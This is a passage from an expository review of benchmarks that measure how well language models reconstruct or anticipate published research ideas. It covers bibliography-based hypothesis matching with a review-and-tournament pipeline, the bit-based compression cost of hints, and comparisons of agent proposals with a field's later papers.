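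Suppose a model proposes five different ideas for a paper and the judges all agree that exactly one is right. Its match rate for that paper is 20%, but the paper counts as a full success under success@5. A model that submitted the right idea five times in different words would have a match rate of 100% and the same success@5.

### What single models recover

The table gives the match rates, with the standard deviation across judges after each machine learning score.

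| Model | Machine learning | Average of six fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.2% ± 2.4 | 13.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% ± 1.9 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 7.6% ± 1.3 | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.2% ± 1.2 | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% ± 0.6 | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 4.6% ± 1.3 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.4% ± 1.3 | 6.3% |

The top four models in machine learning are too close to rank, because only one point separates them and the judges differ by more than that. Across all six fields, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro have a clearer lead.

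All seven models did worst in machine learning, and it isn't obvious why. One possible reason is that a bibliography in chemistry or materials science may name the compound and the effect the paper studies, which leaves fewer ideas to guess from, while a bibliography about training language models fits a great many methods. The top four models also wrote shorter hypotheses for machine learning papers, averaging 45 words compared with 53 to 67 in the other fields, which could have lost them some matches.

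A model that offers five distinct ideas can't get a match rate much above 20%, so 8% is better than it looks. Success@5 is easier to interpret. The best single model in machine learning reached 38.9%, which means that for nearly two papers in five, a typical judge accepted at least one of its ideas as the authors' own. In the other five fields, the best single models reached between 54% and 66%. Success@5 shows how often a model finds the target idea, which PreScience's averages could not, although the two tests used different models and papers.

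### Review and a tournament

Chen and colleagues then combined the four best models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) into a pipeline. Each model writes five hypotheses as before, which makes twenty. The pipeline sorts them into five slots, with the four models' first hypotheses in one slot, their second hypotheses in the next, and so on. The models review one another's hypotheses and can revise them, using only the reference set. Then each slot holds a tournament:

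1. The four candidates play three rounds of one-to-one matches in the Swiss format, which comes from chess and pairs candidates with similar scores while avoiding rematches where possible.
2. In each match, the two models that wrote the candidates sit out. The other two each vote twice, once with each candidate listed first, so a match has four votes.
3. The candidate with the most points wins the slot.

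The five slot winners are the pipeline's answer. Neither the reviewers nor the voters see the target paper.

Voters are instructed to pick the hypothesis that better fits the research idea implied by the bibliography, and not to prefer novelty for its own sake. They are therefore guessing what the authors did rather than choosing the most promising project. This suits the benchmark, but a research group looking for new projects would want a different criterion. The difference matters to Chen and colleagues because the pipeline is part of AI-Professor, a larger system they are developing and ultimately want to use to generate new ideas.

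The three models in the top four that did not propose a winner judge it. To make the comparison fairer, Chen and colleagues also rescored each of the top four using only the other three as judges. On this smaller panel, Kimi K3 had the highest match rate in machine learning, at 9.3%. The pipeline reached 22.9%, about 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.0), and 19.7% on the papers that appeared after every model's estimated knowledge cutoff. In the other fields it reached 36.4% to 41.6%, and the ratio was similar.

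Winning the tournament doesn't guarantee a match. For the physics paper on magnon condensates, one of the pipeline's winning ideas from Claude Opus 4.8 was to heat the gap between two condensates with a laser to control the flow between them. It won every vote in its tournament, but all three judges rejected it. The idea was a more elaborate revision of the model's original interference experiment, but it was no closer to the target.

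### Five ideas from twenty

The pipeline picks its five ideas from twenty, whereas a single model has to submit all five that it writes. To find out how much this advantage could raise the match rate, Chen and colleagues took the twenty hypotheses from before any review and calculated the match rates that different ways of choosing five would produce.

| Which hypotheses count | Machine learning | All 643 papers |
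|---|---|---|
| The five from the best single model in each field | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| One picked at random from each slot (expected value) | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| The best one in each slot, chosen with the verdicts known | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| The best five of all twenty, chosen with the verdicts known | 31.3% | 44.5% |
| The pipeline's five winners | 22.9% | 35.6% |

More candidates don't help if the choice is random, because the other three models' ideas are on average slightly worse than the best model's. Choosing well could help a lot, though. In machine learning, the twenty hypotheses contain the equivalent of 1.7 unanimous matches per paper (20 × 8.5%), and the best five receive about 92% of the yes verdicts.

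The third row is the most useful for explaining the pipeline's gain. If the tournament only chose among the original hypotheses, and chose perfectly, its match rate in machine learning would be 22.0%. The pipeline got 22.9%. Voters who can't see the target paper are very unlikely to choose perfectly, so much of the gain probably comes from the review stage, where the models can rewrite their hypotheses.

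Chen and colleagues conclude that review and selection improve results beyond what a larger pool of ideas would achieve alone. That seems right, especially for the full set of papers, where the pipeline scores almost five points above the perfect chooser. In machine learning the difference is only 0.9 points, and the pipeline's confidence interval runs from 17.9% to 28.4%.

The table doesn't show what the review adds. The review may correct mistakes or make vague hypotheses more specific. It may also just make them longer, or lead the models to put the same idea into several slots. Repetition could lift the pipeline above the perfect chooser without any new insight, because a good idea that originally appeared in one slot could win in three.

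The pipeline also uses more computation than a single model, and Chen and colleagues chose its four members based on their results on these same papers. They plan a better control, in which a single model writes twenty hypotheses that go through the same reviewers, tournament and judges.

### More hits on the same papers

If the pipeline were much better at finding target ideas, it should find them for many more papers. It hardly does.

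| Field | Match rate, best single model | Match rate, pipeline | Success@5, best single model | Success@5, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 9.3% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Astronomy | 15.5% | 36.5% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 16.8% | 38.4% | 60.6% | 59.0% |
| Materials | 15.4% | 40.1% | 54.4% | 63.3% |
| Medicine | 15.8% | 41.6% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Physics | 15.8% | 36.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
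| All papers | 14.6% | 35.6% | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Only materials science shows a sizeable gain in success@5. In chemistry and medicine the pipeline did slightly worse than the best single model.

A short calculation shows how unusual this is. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the standard formula for the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, when each succeeds with probability *p*:

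*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

For a single model in machine learning, *p* is 0.093 and *k* is 5, so the formula gives 1 − 0.907⁵, or 38.6%. The actual figure was 38.9%. For the pipeline, *p* is 0.229, and the formula gives 1 − 0.771⁵, or 72.8%. The actual figure was 40.1%.

The second comparison needs a correction because a judge skips any winner it proposed. Three of the four judges rate each winner, so a judge rates 3.75 of the five on average. With 3.75 attempts, the formula gives about 62%. In the worst case, one model proposed all five winners for every paper. That model would rate none of them and the other three would rate all five, which gives three quarters of 72.8%, or about 55%. This is still well above 40.1%, so the pipeline's matches must be concentrated on a limited set of papers.

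The published figures also show how concentrated the accepted hypotheses were. When a judge accepted at least one hypothesis, it accepted an average of 1.2 out of five from the best single model and about 2.1 from the pipeline, although it usually saw fewer than five from the pipeline.

Uneven difficulty is one possible reason. Schaeffer and colleagues studied models that made many attempts at mathematics problems, and found that the average success rate rose more slowly than the formula for a single problem would predict, because some problems were far harder than others. The pipeline's machine learning results are roughly what one would expect if each idea had a 57% chance of matching for about four papers in ten, and no chance for the rest.

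But papers vary in difficulty for single models too, and the single models' results fit the simple formula almost exactly. A single model's five hypotheses probably differ enough that when one is right, the others tend to be wrong, which spreads its matches over more papers. The pipeline seems to lose this variety. Every slot uses the same voting criterion, so the voters are likely to favour the same reading of the bibliography five times.

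Whether this is a fault depends on how many ideas a researcher will read. The pipeline would be much better for someone with time to read only one, because a random idea from it has a 23% chance of matching the target instead of 9%, but it would offer almost no advantage to someone willing to read five.

Chen and colleagues also compared the pipeline with whichever of the four models did best on each paper. This is a demanding comparison, because choosing the best model for each paper requires knowing the verdicts. In machine learning, the pipeline had a higher match rate on 50 papers, a lower one on 35 and an equal one on 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.13). In each of the other five fields, its advantage was statistically significant.

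### Length and the judges

In machine learning, the pipeline's hypotheses average 93 words, about twice as long as those from single models and half as long as the target papers' titles and abstracts. Chen and colleagues have not yet controlled for length, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the extra words.

Research on other judging tasks conflicts on whether language models favour long texts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose between paired chatbot answers and found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found clear differences between model families. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judges, including a Llama model, leaned towards the longer one, while Claude leaned towards the shorter and GPT-4o had almost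 no preference.

Judges in both studies chose the better answer, whereas Reconstruction's judges look for one particular idea. Even a judge with no preference for long answers could therefore accept long hypotheses more often than short ones.

The judges also apply different standards. The pipeline's match rate of 22.9% in machine learning has a standard deviation of 6.0 points across the four judges, so a strict judge might put it at 17% and a lenient one at 29%. In astronomy, the match rate is 36.5% and the standard deviation is 11.4 points. The confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because Chen and colleagues calculated them by resampling papers while keeping the judges fixed. The ratio of the pipeline's match rate to a single model's is probably more reliable than either rate, since a lenient judge tends to raise both.

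GLM-5.2 may account for much of the disagreement among the judges. When Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 judged GLM-5.2's machine learning hypotheses, their match rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. In the three panels that included GLM-5.2 as a judge, the standard deviation was between 1.6 and 3.0 points. The spread is also smallest for GLM-5.2's hypotheses in every other field, which suggests that GLM-5.2 uses a different threshold for a match than the other three judges. Judges with the same average match rate may still accept different hypotheses.

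Success@5 is especially sensitive to lenient judging because the judge needs to accept only one of five hypotheses. If a judge accepted one in twenty wrong hypotheses, a model with no correct ideas would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the papers. The missing test for GIANTS, with targets from the wrong papers, would also help measure this error.

Without a human check of the verdicts, nobody knows which judge is closest to the right threshold. When Chen and colleagues run one, the percentage of agreement won't be enough. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of one set of answer pairs, but its score on Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

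*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The problem would be worse in Reconstruction, where most verdicts are no. If experts accepted 9% of a model's hypotheses, a judge that rejected every hypothesis would agree with them 91% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

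## Tests that give no references and charge for hints

Every test so far gives the model something taken from the finished paper, such as its problem or its references, without measuring how much it helps. *Priced Guidance* (Wen et al., October 2026) gives the model no references. The model can get hints about the target paper by asking multiple-choice questions, and the test adds up the information in the answers. The total, in bits, is the compression cost.

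### Bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. To find one card among eight, a player can ask three such questions, each of which halves the number of cards left, so the card takes three bits to identify. If the answers aren't equally likely, an answer with probability *p* carries

*information in bits = −log₂ p*

An answer with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3. An answer that was 90% likely carries only 0.15 bits because it was expected, while one that was 1% likely carries 6.6. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so answers with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 carry 4 bits together, and the chance of guessing both is 1/16, or 2⁻⁴. Ten extra bits make a lucky guess about a thousand times less likely.

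Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that developers already train language models on this quantity. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and training lowers the average number of bits the real text carries. A model that predicts a text well can therefore be used to store it in fewer bits. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, cites earlier experiments in which the models that compressed text best also tended to do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Wen and colleagues apply the same measure to research ideas, where the exact wording doesn't matter.

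### How the questions work

The model under test is called the generator. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the target paper, and a third acts as the judge. A run goes as follows:

1. The generator thinks about what the paper might be, then writes a question with a fixed list of answers and a probability for each. The probabilities must add up to 1, and none can be zero.
2. The guide picks one of the answers. It can't add an explanation or an answer of its own.
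3. An answer to which the generator gave probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits to the cost.
4. The generator reads the answer and either asks another question or submits an idea.
5. The judge compares the idea with the summary. If it accepts the idea only some of the time, that adds −log₂ of the acceptance rate. An idea that passes two evaluations out of three costs another 0.58 bits.

The sum is the compression cost, *K*. A generator can't lower it by assigning high probability to every answer, because raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the others. It does best when its probabilities are accurate.

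Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015 that made very deep networks practical. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, so each layer learns only a correction to its input. In the example, the generator's first question is about the research field, and it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. The guide picks computer vision, and this hint counts as −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. After two more questions, the generator proposes using shortcuts so that layers learn corrections, and the judge accepts the proposal.

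The three answers add up to 7.38 bits, so the last two account for 5.64. The chance of guessing all three is 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 170. These probabilities are made up, and real runs total far more bits.

### From a cost to a probability

The reason for measuring hints this carefully is that the cost puts a limit on how unlikely the model is to produce the idea with no hints at all. In an unguided run, the generator asks the same kinds of questions, but a random draw from its own probabilities replaces the guide. If it gave computer vision 30%, it goes on as if the answer were computer vision 30% of the time. Wen and colleagues prove that

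*chance of success without the guide ≥ average of 2^−K over guided runs*

The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Fix every random choice the generator makes, apart from the answers to its questions. The answers then determine everything it writes.
2. In an unguided run, the chance of drawing exactly the answers that the guide picked is the product of their probabilities. This equals 2 to the power of minus their total cost.
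3. When this happens, the generator ends with the same idea as in the guided run, and the judge accepts it at the same rate. Multiplying by this rate gives 2^−K.
4. Other sequences of answers might also lead to an acceptable idea, so the real chance is at least 2^−K.
5. Averaging over the random choices gives the result.

The formula averages 2^−K, so runs with a small K dominate the result. If K is 10 bits in half the runs and 30 bits in the other half, the average is about 2⁻¹¹. Using the average K of 20 bits would give 2⁻²⁰, a correct but much weaker limit.

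The theorem holds for any guide, however capable, because only the chosen answers reach the generator. It holds even if the guide gives false answers, although the generator would then usually make no progress and the resulting limit would be useless.

The result is only a lower bound, and the true chance could be far higher, because the cost includes just one route to the idea. The cost also depends on the scaffold, the fixed procedure that tells the generator what kinds of questions to ask, and on how well the guide chooses. A better scaffold, a better guide or a more lenient judge would lower the cost without any change in the model being tested. The bound also applies only to unguided runs of the same scaffold, which is an unusual way to come up with a research idea. It doesn't directly measure how often the model would propose the idea if simply asked for one.

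### Two standards for a match

In the experiments, all generators begin with the same two steps. They locate the paper in a tree of 3,035 deep learning topics, going down one level at a time, then choose among 11 types of contribution, such as a method, a dataset or a theory. All options at each step have equal probability. After this, the guide chooses between two kinds of hint:

- **Multiple choice** asks about one open aspect of the idea. It offers eight specific answers, plus two for when none of them is right or the question itself isn't useful.
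- **Keyword** asks what kind of concept is missing, then offers 64 phrases of that kind. If the right phrase isn't among them, the guide can reveal its first two letters, and the generator proposes 16 phrases that begin with them.

The guide can also send the generator's current ideas to the judge. If a run goes badly, the guide can return the generator to an earlier question, and the generator keeps no record of anything after that point. The abandoned questions add no bits, but a second attempt from the same answer adds 5.3 bits.

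GPT-5.5 judges the ideas by two standards. The *Directional judge* accepts an idea that addresses the same specific problem as the paper with the same type of contribution, even if the method differs, as long as the idea is concrete and about as sensible as the real one. The *Essence judge* also requires the paper's central object and the mechanism that defines it, but ignores details such as datasets and exact formulas. Each run must pass the Directional judge before going on to the Essence judge. The generator learns when it has passed, which is also a hint and adds about 2 bits.

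*DelTA* (2026) illustrates the difference between the Directional and Essence judges. The paper is about reinforcement learning for language models, where a long answer often gets a single score at the end, so the training method needs a way to divide the credit among the words. After 21.6 bits of hints, Opus 5 proposed restarting the answer from several points and checking which steps made success more likely. The Directional judge accepted this. The Essence judge accepted only a later proposal, at 46.4 bits, to compare how each word would change the model with how successful and failed answers would change it. Chen and colleagues' judge is closer to the Essence standard, because it rejects a different approach to the same problem.

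### A run from start to finish

*SkillNet* (2026) describes a shared library of skills for AI agents. Agents often have to relearn tasks they have already worked out how to do, and the library stores what they learned so that other agents can use it. Wen and colleagues follow a run in which Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reconstructs this idea.

| Bits so far | What the generator's idea contains |
|---|---|
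| 11.9 | The field: memory, retrieval and use of knowledge in language agents |
| 32.8 | Infrastructure for a library of reusable skills |
| 48.2 | A shared hub to which many agents and users contribute, with a language model checking the contributions; the Directional judge accepts |
| 62.0 | A "skill ontology", which organises the skills and the relations between them |
| 64.1 | The completed idea, which passes all three Essence evaluations |

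The final proposal is recognisably SkillNet, but it omits that SkillNet also creates skills automatically from sources such as code repositories. The generator proposed checking skills for correctness, usefulness, generality and redundancy, whereas SkillNet rates each one for safety, completeness, ease of execution, ease of maintenance and cost.

Fable 5 passed at 64.1 bits, but it needed a hint to get the term "ontology" and then had to work out how an ontology would fit into a shared hub. The pass therefore doesn't mean that it worked out the ontology from the rest of the idea. The number of bits measures how unexpected the missing piece was, and a generator can pass the judge even if hints supplied most of the central concepts.

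### Results on 87 papers

Between May 1 and September 6, 2026, each test paper ranked first among the day's papers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models and datasets. The team excluded any paper that a generator could describe from its title alone. Claude Opus 5 summarized the target ideas, and Fable 5 was the guide. Spending per paper in each run was capped at $50 for the generator and $15 each for the guide and the judge.

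The table gives the amount of hints needed, in bits. A run that failed within its budget counts as needing infinitely many bits, so the median is the number of bits at which a model had succeeded on half of all 87 papers.

| Generator | Directional median | Essence median | Essence cost covering 80% of papers | Papers failed (Essence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.2 | 69.9 | 104.3 | 16 |
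| Opus 5 | 47.4 | 70.4 | 141.3 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6 | 71.6 | 111.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7 | 94.7 | 141.9 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 59.9 | 102.4 | not reached | 31 |
| Ensemble of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra | 43.2 | 55.8 | about 82 | 2 |

Fable 5.1's median of 69.9 bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−69.9, or about 10⁻²¹. For a typical paper, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about one in a billion trillion unguided runs. The team needed the theorem because nobody could measure such a small probability by running the model repeatedly.

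Each model had one run per paper, but the theorem is about an average over runs. A lucky run could therefore make a model look better than it is, though rarely by much. The average of 2^−K over runs can't exceed the true chance, so the probability that a run gives a K more than 10 bits too low is at most 1 in 1,024.

The ensemble picks one of the three models at random, so its total is log₂ 3, or 1.6, bits more than that of whichever model does best on the paper. The extra bits are worth adding because the models' totals often differ widely. For *Compile by Training* (2026), Astra needed 40.2 bits, Fable 5.1 needed 72.8 and Opus 5 needed 141.3. The ensemble's median is 14.1 bits lower than Fable 5.1's, which makes the lower bound about 18,000 times higher.

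Some of these differences are due to chance. When the team ran Opus 5 twice on 40 earlier papers, the medians under the Directional judge differed by only 1.4 bits, but the bit totals for individual papers were only moderately correlated between runs. An ensemble of the two runs had a median of 41.6 bits, compared with 45.0 for the first run alone.

### Failures

All five models failed on two papers under the Essence standard. One is the technical report on Kimi K3, which was also the only paper on which every model failed the Directional judge. The other describes the training of DeepSeek-V4 models on a particular kind of supercomputer. Wen and colleagues attribute the Kimi K3 failure to the number of separate techniques in the model. Technical reports like this may not have one central idea to recover. The ensemble's cost did not correlate significantly with the length of the paper or its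 summary, so length doesn't seem to be the reason.

Other failures are hard to explain as a lack of ideas. Fable 5.1 never passed the Directional judge on a paper about multi-agent research systems, although the other four models passed with 34 to 47 bits of hints. Some runs may have stopped because they ran out of money or had technical problems. In an earlier experiment with Astra, three cases were unfinished, one because the budget was spent, one because of a timeout, and one because the record of the guide's usage was missing.

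### What gzip has to do with it

The team also reports that the gzip program needs a median of 5,712 bits to store the summary of a target idea. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, explains that gzip saves space by replacing repeated text with a short reference to an earlier copy in the previous 32 kilobytes. A summary of a few paragraphs has little repetition, so gzip only reduced the median from 10,008 bits to 5,712.

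Comparing 5,712 bits with 69.9 overstates the result, because gzip uses no knowledge of machine learning and has to reproduce every character. A fairer comparison uses GLM 5.3 for both tasks, since its weights are public and the team could read off the probability of each word. Storing the exact summary took GLM 5.3 a median of 1,147 bits, and reaching an idea that passed the Essence judge took 102.4. So, measured with GLM 5.3, about 91% of the information in the summary is wording and details that don't affect the judge's verdict.

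### Where the bits go

For the 74 papers on which Opus 5 passed the Essence judge, the average cost was 72.2 bits:

| Source of the cost | Average bits |
|---|---|
| Field | 11.6 |
| Type of contribution | 3.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 4.6 |
| Keywords | 43.7 |
| Corrections to the draft idea | 0.7 |
| Submitting ideas to the judge | 3.3 |
| Retries | 2.5 |
| Moving on to the Essence stage | 2.3 |

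The first two rows provide almost no information about Opus 5. The options had equal probability, so specifying one of 11 contribution types takes log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, for any model. Specifying the field takes about as many bits as picking one of the 3,035 topics at random. A generator that could set its own probabilities would probably need fewer bits, since more than a quarter of the 87 titles mention agents.

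Keywords make up 61% of the cost. A fifth of the selected keywords needed a letter hint because the right phrase wasn't among the 64 that Opus 5 had proposed, and these made up 45% of the keyword cost. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the information is needed for concepts outside the model's initial guesses. This seems right, though some of the cost may come from finding the expected name for something the model had already described in other words.

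### How much depends on the setup

The team tried several changes on 40 papers from March and April 2026. The figures here are medians under the Directional judge unless stated otherwise.

The largest change came from post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model, but GLM 5.2 needed 100.6 bits of hints and GLM 5.3 needed only 53.4. The experiment can't show whether GLM 5.3 has better ideas or is just better at writing useful questions and accurate probabilities within a complicated procedure.

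More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from high to the maximum increased the charge for hints from 45.0 bits to 54.6, although it succeeded on all 40 papers instead of 39. For Fable 5.1, the same change lowered the charge slightly, from 48.9 bits to 46.6, but the two runs used different guides.

Astra's score, where lower is better, varied with how the team ran it. Submitting eight ideas at a time instead of one lowered the score from 63.7 bits to 53.1, but made almost no difference under the Essence judge. Changing how the earlier conversation was summarised when it got too long lowered the Essence score from 74.9 bits to 68.1. On the 87 test papers, the three best models' median Essence scores are less than 2 bits apart. Details of the setup can shift a model's score by several times that amount, so the order of these three means very little. Setup is less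 likely to explain the gap of about 30 bits between them and GLM 5.3.

Replacing the Fable 5 guide with Opus 5 changed the number of bits an Opus 5 generator needed by only 0.1. But both guides are Anthropic models, as is the model that wrote the summaries. An Anthropic generator might be more likely to propose phrases that an Anthropic guide matches to these summaries. Using a guide and summaries from another company's models would test this.

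### Why a high cost doesn't rule out good ideas

Wen and colleagues warn that a chance of 10⁻²¹ doesn't show that models are hopeless at research. The figure is for one particular paper, and a model can write excellent work even if it has almost no chance of writing that specific paper.

Wen and colleagues' baseline for GLM 5.3 is 1,147 bits, which means the model has about a 10⁻³⁴⁵ chance of writing a typical summary word for word. Yet it can easily write a clear summary of a research idea. Similarly, a model can be very unlikely to produce the published idea and still produce good ones, because the published idea is only one of many good possibilities. Wen and colleagues therefore use compressed length to compare models, not as a threshold that a model must reach before it can produce good ideas by itself.

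If a model needed little hinting, that would show it has a reasonable chance of producing the idea at least once in many attempts, but not that it could tell which attempt was worth pursuing.

### What a bibliography is worth

Compression cost allows a rough comparison with the tests that supply references. Given the bibliography of a machine learning paper, the best single model tested by Chen and colleagues matched the target idea with 8.2% of its hypotheses, which is equivalent to −log₂ 0.082, or 3.6 bits. Fable 5.1's compression cost was 69.9 bits. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, so the difference of about 66 bits is only a rough estimate of how much information a bibliography provides.

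The 8.2% is an average over papers, while the 69.9 bits is a median. A few easy papers can make an average probability fairly high even if the typical paper is very hard. Averaging 2^−K over the 87 papers, with failures counted as zero, gives about 37 bits for Opus 5 instead of its median of 70.4. Three papers that needed between 30.9 and 33.3 bits account for nearly all of this average. Comparing averages shrinks the gap between the two results from about 66 bits to 33.

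Even 33 bits is probably too high. Chen and colleagues counted matches directly, but the 37 bits comes from a lower bound on the probability of a match without hints, so the true probability could be much higher. The two tests also used different models, judges and papers. Some of Chen and colleagues' papers may have been in the models' training data, and the Hugging Face papers include many technical reports and large systems, which may be harder to reconstruct.

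A bibliography still seems to reveal a lot about a paper's idea. Opus 5 needed about 15 bits just for the field and the type of contribution, and dozens of relevant abstracts would show a model the field. A generator that assigned realistic probabilities to popular topics would need fewer bits, so ten might be a fair guess for the field alone. That would make a correct idea about a thousand times more likely. The abstracts also name many of the techniques that the paper builds on, and concepts like these accounted for most of the bits in Priced Guidance.

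The method could directly estimate how much information a bibliography supplies by having the same generator attempt the same papers with and without their bibliographies, then comparing the compression costs. Wen and colleagues did not run this experiment.

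## Comparing many generated ideas with what a field published

Most of the tests so far accept only one right answer per case. If a model proposes an idea that a different group publishes a month later, the judge marks it wrong. Comparing many generated ideas with everything a field later published avoids part of this problem, because an idea can match any of thousands of papers. Researchers can also use this comparison to check whether models propose the same kinds of research as people, even when the specific ideas differ.

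The share of generated ideas that match a published paper depends heavily on what counts as a match. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them after searching earlier papers, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea matched a paper if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. By this rule, 81% of the ideas written with search and 42% of the others matched at least one paper. These embeddings give nearly all pairs of AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, so the threshold is less strict than it sounds. At 0.93, almost every idea matched something.

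Jiang also found that, among ideas written with search, those an LLM judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on a measure based on the citations and venues of the matching papers (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound new. But an idea that really is new should also resemble fewer later papers, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong.

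### Literature frozen at the end of 2025

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues use a stricter comparison and far more ideas. They had AI agents write proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with the papers that appeared between January and August 2026. The areas are machine learning systems (5,188 papers in 2026), code generation (3,375), world models (1,867) and automated research (1,136). A world model is a learned simulation that predicts how an environment will respond to an action.

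Each agent has up to 20 steps to search the literature, take notes and write one proposal, and it can cite only papers from the frozen collection. There are four set-ups:

- **Free:** the agent gets a description of the research area and nothing else.
- **Topic:** it also gets a broad topic to work on.
- **Landscape:** instead of a topic, it gets the area's 100 most common tasks, methods and combinations of the two in 2025, with the share of papers that used each.
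- **Frontier:** it gets a topic and can read proposals that other agents wrote in an earlier round.

Six models wrote 300 proposals for each area and set-up, or 28,800 in all. Further experiments brought the total to more than 90,000.

*Citation matching* measures whether the agents build on the same work as the field. For a proposal and a paper, it starts from

*overlap = works cited by both / works cited by either*

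If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share five, their overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. Zhong and colleagues average the overlap between each proposal and its closest paper, then between each paper and its closest proposal. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is high only when both are high. Proposals that all cite the same popular area of the literature would do well on the first average but badly on the second.

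*Idea matching* uses the five-slot summaries described earlier (contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), with more weight on the slots where human papers rarely agree. For each 2026 paper, the judge reads the five most similar proposals, and a slot counts as covered if any of them agrees on it:

*idea matching = average over papers of (weight of covered slots / weight of all slots)*

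On 40 pairs of summaries, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 87.5% of the time on both the problem and the approach, 72.5% on the plan and 70% on the motivation. About half of the sampled pairs were matches, so guessing would give about 50% agreement.

### The human level

Papers in the same field don't usually duplicate one another, so a score near 100% is unrealistic. For a realistic comparison, Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, treating every other paper as a proposal. This *human level* was between 16% and 21% for citation matching and between 11% and 14% for idea matching, depending on the area.

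The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Their proposals covered about 2% of the weighted content of the 2026 papers, while other papers covered about 12%. No set of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

Telling the agents more about their field made little difference. The landscape set-up gave them the fullest overview, but it had the lowest citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons. Assigned topics made the proposals much more varied but not much closer to the published papers. Later training data did not help either. The two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than the four newer ones.

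Part of the gap could come from the number of proposals, because a paper is more likely to have a close match among 5,187 other papers than among 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having two models generate as many proposals as there were papers, which made the sets 3.8 to 17 times larger. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

The human level is still a slightly unfair standard. People who published in August 2026 could read papers that others had published that spring, and one group may release several related papers in a year. A researcher who stopped reading at the end of 2025 would probably fall short of the human level too, but nobody has measured by how much.

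### The same problem with a different method

Zhong and colleagues break down idea matching by slot for two models. The table averages their results over the four areas, and averages the models' results over the four set-ups as well. Each figure is the share of 2026 papers that matched at least one close proposal, or one other paper, on that slot.

| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
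|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models find the papers' problems far more often than their approaches. Much of this gap arises because an approach is more specific than a problem, and human papers also rarely share an approach. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reaches 8% of the human rate on problems, 5% on approaches and 1% on plans, while Llama 4 Scout stays between 23% and 34% on all four slots. Relative to the human rate, approaches and plans are therefore clearly harder than problems for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only slightly harder for Llama 4 Scout. Both models also miss most of the problems.

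One example concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each word. On a device with little memory, most experts sit in slow storage, and fetching them causes delays. *ReMoE* (2026) retrains the router, the part that selects the experts, so that it selects recently used ones more often. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B would leave the model unchanged and use the topic of the prompt to predict which experts to fetch in advance. The judge found that its problem and motivation matched the paper's, but its approach and plan did not. Another proposal from Qwen3.8-27B would retrain only the router to reuse experts, and it matched on all four. Both proposals sound like reasonable ways to reduce the delay, so the first one's failure to match the paper's approach and plan doesn't show that it was a bad idea.

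A separate analysis suggests that the agents can find a field's broad subjects but combine them differently. Zhong and colleagues labelled the tasks and methods in each proposal and paper on automated research. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the frontier set-up covered 94% of the papers' task labels and 91% of their method labels, but only 50% of their task-method pairs. Even the 50% figure is generous, because these proposals had twice as many pairs each as the papers did.

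### What expert reviewers thought of the misses

An unmatched proposal might be a good idea that the field overlooked. To find out how often this happens, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 people with reviewing experience to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals each matched one of these papers, at least on the problem. The remaining proposals and papers had no match. Every document got two reviews, and no reviewer saw both documents in a matching pair.

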